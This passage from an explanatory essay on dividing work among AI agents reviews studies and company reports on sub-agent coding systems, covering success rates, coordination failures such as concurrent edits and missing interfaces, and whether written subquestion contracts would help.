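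This is encouraging for factored reasoning, because one agent can hand out the work and still get most of the benefit of seeing the whole. But it doesn't show that a written contract made the difference, because using a planner instead of two unaware agents changes several things at once. The planner knows both requests, decides what to tell each sub-agent, and receives both results.

The result also depends on the planner. Mediratta and colleagues ran all 155 pairs with three open-weight models, each in two coding systems. On average, delegation lowered these models' success rates by 14 points on contradictory pairs and 13 on the others, compared with 4 and 9 for Claude Opus 4.8.

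| Arrangement | Contradictory | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 60% | 72% |
| A planner with both requests and two sub-agents | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |

On the pairs that needed a shared interface, these planners did only six points better than two agents that didn't know about each other. Although the planners knew both requests, they evidently didn't always give the sub-agents a usable interface. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code worked better and needed no planner. In a question tree, one worker can likewise answer its subquestion first and pass the answer to the next worker, who has to wait for it.

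### One agent that splits its own task

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, studied divided work on a larger scale, using systems that programmers can already buy. They tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. In each system, the main agent decides as it works whether to create sub-agents, how many to create, and what to ask them to do. The researchers ran 354 tasks on each system, once with sub-agents allowed and once without, for 2,124 runs in total.

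The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first without sub-agents and then with them. A fifth benchmark, ProgramBench, is missing because no system fully solved any of its tasks.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fix one issue | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| RepoZero: rebuild code in another language | 40 → 41 | 43 → 27 | 37 → 39 |
| NL2Repo: build a project from a description | 35 → 58 | 58 → 65 | 58 → 46 |
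| LoopsBench: long series of dependent changes | 21 → 25 | 7 → 21 | 25 → 25 |

On the short fixes in SWE-bench Verified, sub-agents did not help Codex and made the other two systems much worse. They were most useful on LoopsBench, whose tasks need the most code. There, all three systems passed more individual tests, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. But LoopsBench contributed only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's improvement from 7 to 21 per cent means it solved six tasks instead of two. Each system ran each task only once in each mode. The losses on SWE-bench Verified are better established than the gains on LoopsBench because SWE-bench Verified contributed 100 tasks.

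The systems used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them. Working in parallel didn't usually save time either. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and benchmark. When a system solved a task both with and without sub-agents, it finished sooner with them in 28 per cent of cases.

These results reflect both how well current systems decide whether to split work and how well splitting itself performs. A system that assigned short fixes to one agent would have avoided most of the losses. Li and colleagues also found some clear benefits when they compared successful runs with the single-agent versions. In one run, eight sub-agents handled packaging and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, and the time fell from 734 to 468 seconds. In another, the main agent and a sub-agent each built the same game environment, and the main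 agent combined the best parts of the two. In a third, a sub-agent checking one part of a cryptography exercise found a mathematical requirement that the main agent then used to correct its method.

### How often the missing piece was a contract

Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs in which a system could use sub-agents. Two annotators checked each run for coordination failures and gave each run that had them one or more labels from a list of 28. They found failures in 650 runs and applied 804 labels. The table groups some of these labels and describes them in plain words.

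| Failure | Instances |
|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordination | 213 |
| The division of work left too little time or effort for essential parts | 166 |
| Sub-agents' work started, ended or joined the rest at the wrong time | 166 |
| Agents disturbed each other's temporary files or tools | 54 |
| A sub-agent's instructions left out a requirement | 23 |
| Nobody received a necessary part of the work | 16 |
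| Sub-agents building related parts had no agreed interface | 5 |

Incomplete instructions and missing interfaces, the two problems that a subquestion contract addresses most directly, account for 28 of the 804 instances (3.5 per cent). Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against treating contracts as central to the problem. These main agents had far more trouble with shared files and deadlines.

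Kimi Code ran into a missing interface while rebuilding python-fsutil, a Python package for working with files. The main agent assigned parts of the package to some sub-agents and the tests to others, but didn't give them a complete description of the functions they shared. The sub-agent responsible for file permissions wrote a function that returned an integer, but the sub-agent writing the tests expected a string such as "755". Other tests assumed different function signatures. When the main agent first ran the tests on the assembled package, nine failed, and it had to reconcile the code with the tests.

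The same kind of mismatch caused most of the silent failures in ParallACT, but here the main agent could detect and fix it because it could see both halves, had a test that ran them together, and still had time to make repairs. In a question tree without such a test, an answer in the wrong form could go unnoticed if the asker guessed what it meant.

The count of 5 failures involving an interface is probably too low. Annotators applied an average of only 1.24 labels to each affected run, and some failures prevent others from appearing. In 282 instances, the main agent had used up its time on too many sub-agents, or sub-agents had stopped before they finished. When parts of a program are missing at the deadline, nobody can find out whether they would have worked together.

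A label can also describe only the most visible part of a failure with more than one cause. In one Codex run, the main agent wrote a Rust program and its supporting modules, and a sub-agent then replaced the main file with one that relied on a different module layout. Li and colleagues count this as a concurrent write. Separate folders would have prevented the overwriting, but somebody would still have had to reconcile the agents' incompatible layouts. An agreed layout might have prevented both problems.

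The count may also be low because the main agents often supplied an interface. When Kimi Code rebuilt seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences, it first wrote the code that all the commands would share, then gave 20 sub-agents their files along with the shared interface. Runs like this add nothing to the number of missing contracts. Measuring the effect of the interfaces would require removing them from some runs, but the study varied only whether the system could create sub-agents.

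Some of the figures may also overstate the importance of contracts, because the labels record trouble during the work even when it didn't affect the result. In one run labelled as having incomplete instructions, nobody told a sub-agent to add certain details to a package's list of exports, so it left them out. The package still passed all its tests.

The seqtk run failed because the plan for combining the parts relied on a false assumption about time. The interface between the parts was in place, and no description of the code would have fixed the problem. The main agent handed out the commands 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute limit and waited for all 20 sub-agents to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back in time, and the finished program lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

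The five-field subquestion contract has no field for a deadline or for which files a worker may change, the issue behind the largest group of failures here. Like Hoare's rules, it leaves out side effects. Coding agents need a field for side effects because they work by changing things. Workers who only return a written answer need one less, so the 213 concurrent writes are weak evidence about question trees. But even when all failures involving shared files or tools are excluded, incomplete instructions and missing interfaces make up only about 5 per cent of the rest.

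In 16 instances, some necessary work was assigned to no one. This group of failures is small but would matter a great deal in a question tree. Kimi Code once divided a package among five sub-agents, assigning them the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client. It assigned none of them the core module on which the package depended, and the result passed none of the official tests. Checking individual contracts can't reveal this kind of mistake, because every sub-agent could fulfill a perfect contract while the list of parts still omitted one.

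### What companies report from their own systems

Companies that build coding agents have described their experience with larger projects. These first-hand accounts come from people with products to promote, and none includes a controlled comparison, but they cover projects much longer than most of the experiments.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published on 12 June 2025 by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was an early warning about these failures. Yan imagines an agent that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The agent asks one sub-agent for the background and another for the bird, but the background is in the style of a different game and the bird moves in the wrong way. Giving both sub-agents the original request helps with the misunderstandings, but the bird and the background may still differ in visual style, because the sub-agents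 acted on "conflicting assumptions not prescribed upfront". Yan concluded that every action contains unstated decisions, and advised most developers to use one agent that can see everything done so far.

His example is invented, but it shows a difficulty with contracts. A splitter could specify the visual style once somebody pointed out that it mattered. But there are many similar choices, such as the speed of the pipes and the size of the bird, and a list of them all would amount to most of the design.

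Cursor, which makes a code editor, came to a different conclusion in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (14 January 2026), which describes how hundreds of agents worked on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for the lock. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents then chose small, safe changes and none of them took responsibility for the difficult parts.

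Cursor replaced this with planners, which create tasks and can add more planners for particular areas, and workers, which each complete a task without consulting other workers. This structure resembles a question tree. According to Lin, hundreds of workers then added code to the same project with few conflicts and wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried using a separate agent to integrate the work, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

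A low number of merge conflicts means only that the workers rarely edited the same lines, so this result may not contradict Cognition's warning. Lin gives no figure for how often their changes were incompatible in other ways. Cursor's workers also had an advantage over isolated ones, because each could start from code that included others' finished work and could find the assumptions built into it.

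Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The experiment used no planner. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, did the work, and merged it with the other agents' work. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) dates the account to 5 February 2026 and reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

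Carlini put most of his effort into tests rather than instructions or interfaces. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one and make progress. The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

His solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it failed, an agent could move some of the files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could now look for different bugs. This was possible because the two compilers were interchangeable for each file. Meyer wanted contracts to make software parts in general interchangeable in the same way.

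This search still missed some faults. Carlini found pairs of files that worked when the new compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both, so the agents had to test combinations of files. A thousand files would form 499,500 pairs, so it helps to test large groups and subdivide only the ones that fail. Each trial needs an automatic check that the whole program works. Someone checking a question tree could likewise replace a few doubtful answers with trusted ones and see whether the conclusion changes, but they would need a source of trusted answers and a way to recognise a correct conclusion.

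By 22 April 2026, Cognition had partly changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still considers it impractical for most real software to have several agents write code at once. He notes that the compiler and the browser had a simple test of success, which most projects lack. But he reports good results when several agents contribute ideas and only one writes. An agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and the company classes about 58 per cent of them as severe. The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen the earlier conversation. It then has to work out from the code what Devin assumed, so it is less likely to share a mistaken guess.

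Cognition has also begun to let one Devin split a large task among others. The company found that manager agents wrote overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the manager lacked detailed context about the code. They also wrote as if their sub-agents had information that only the manager had seen. The same instructions can therefore have both faults, and a longer contract would correct only the missing information.

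Yan also lists as unsolved the problem of how a sub-agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. He suggests that agents don't do this by default because nobody has trained them in situations that required it. An agent that had just added a cache to the price service would have had this kind of news to report to the other agent.
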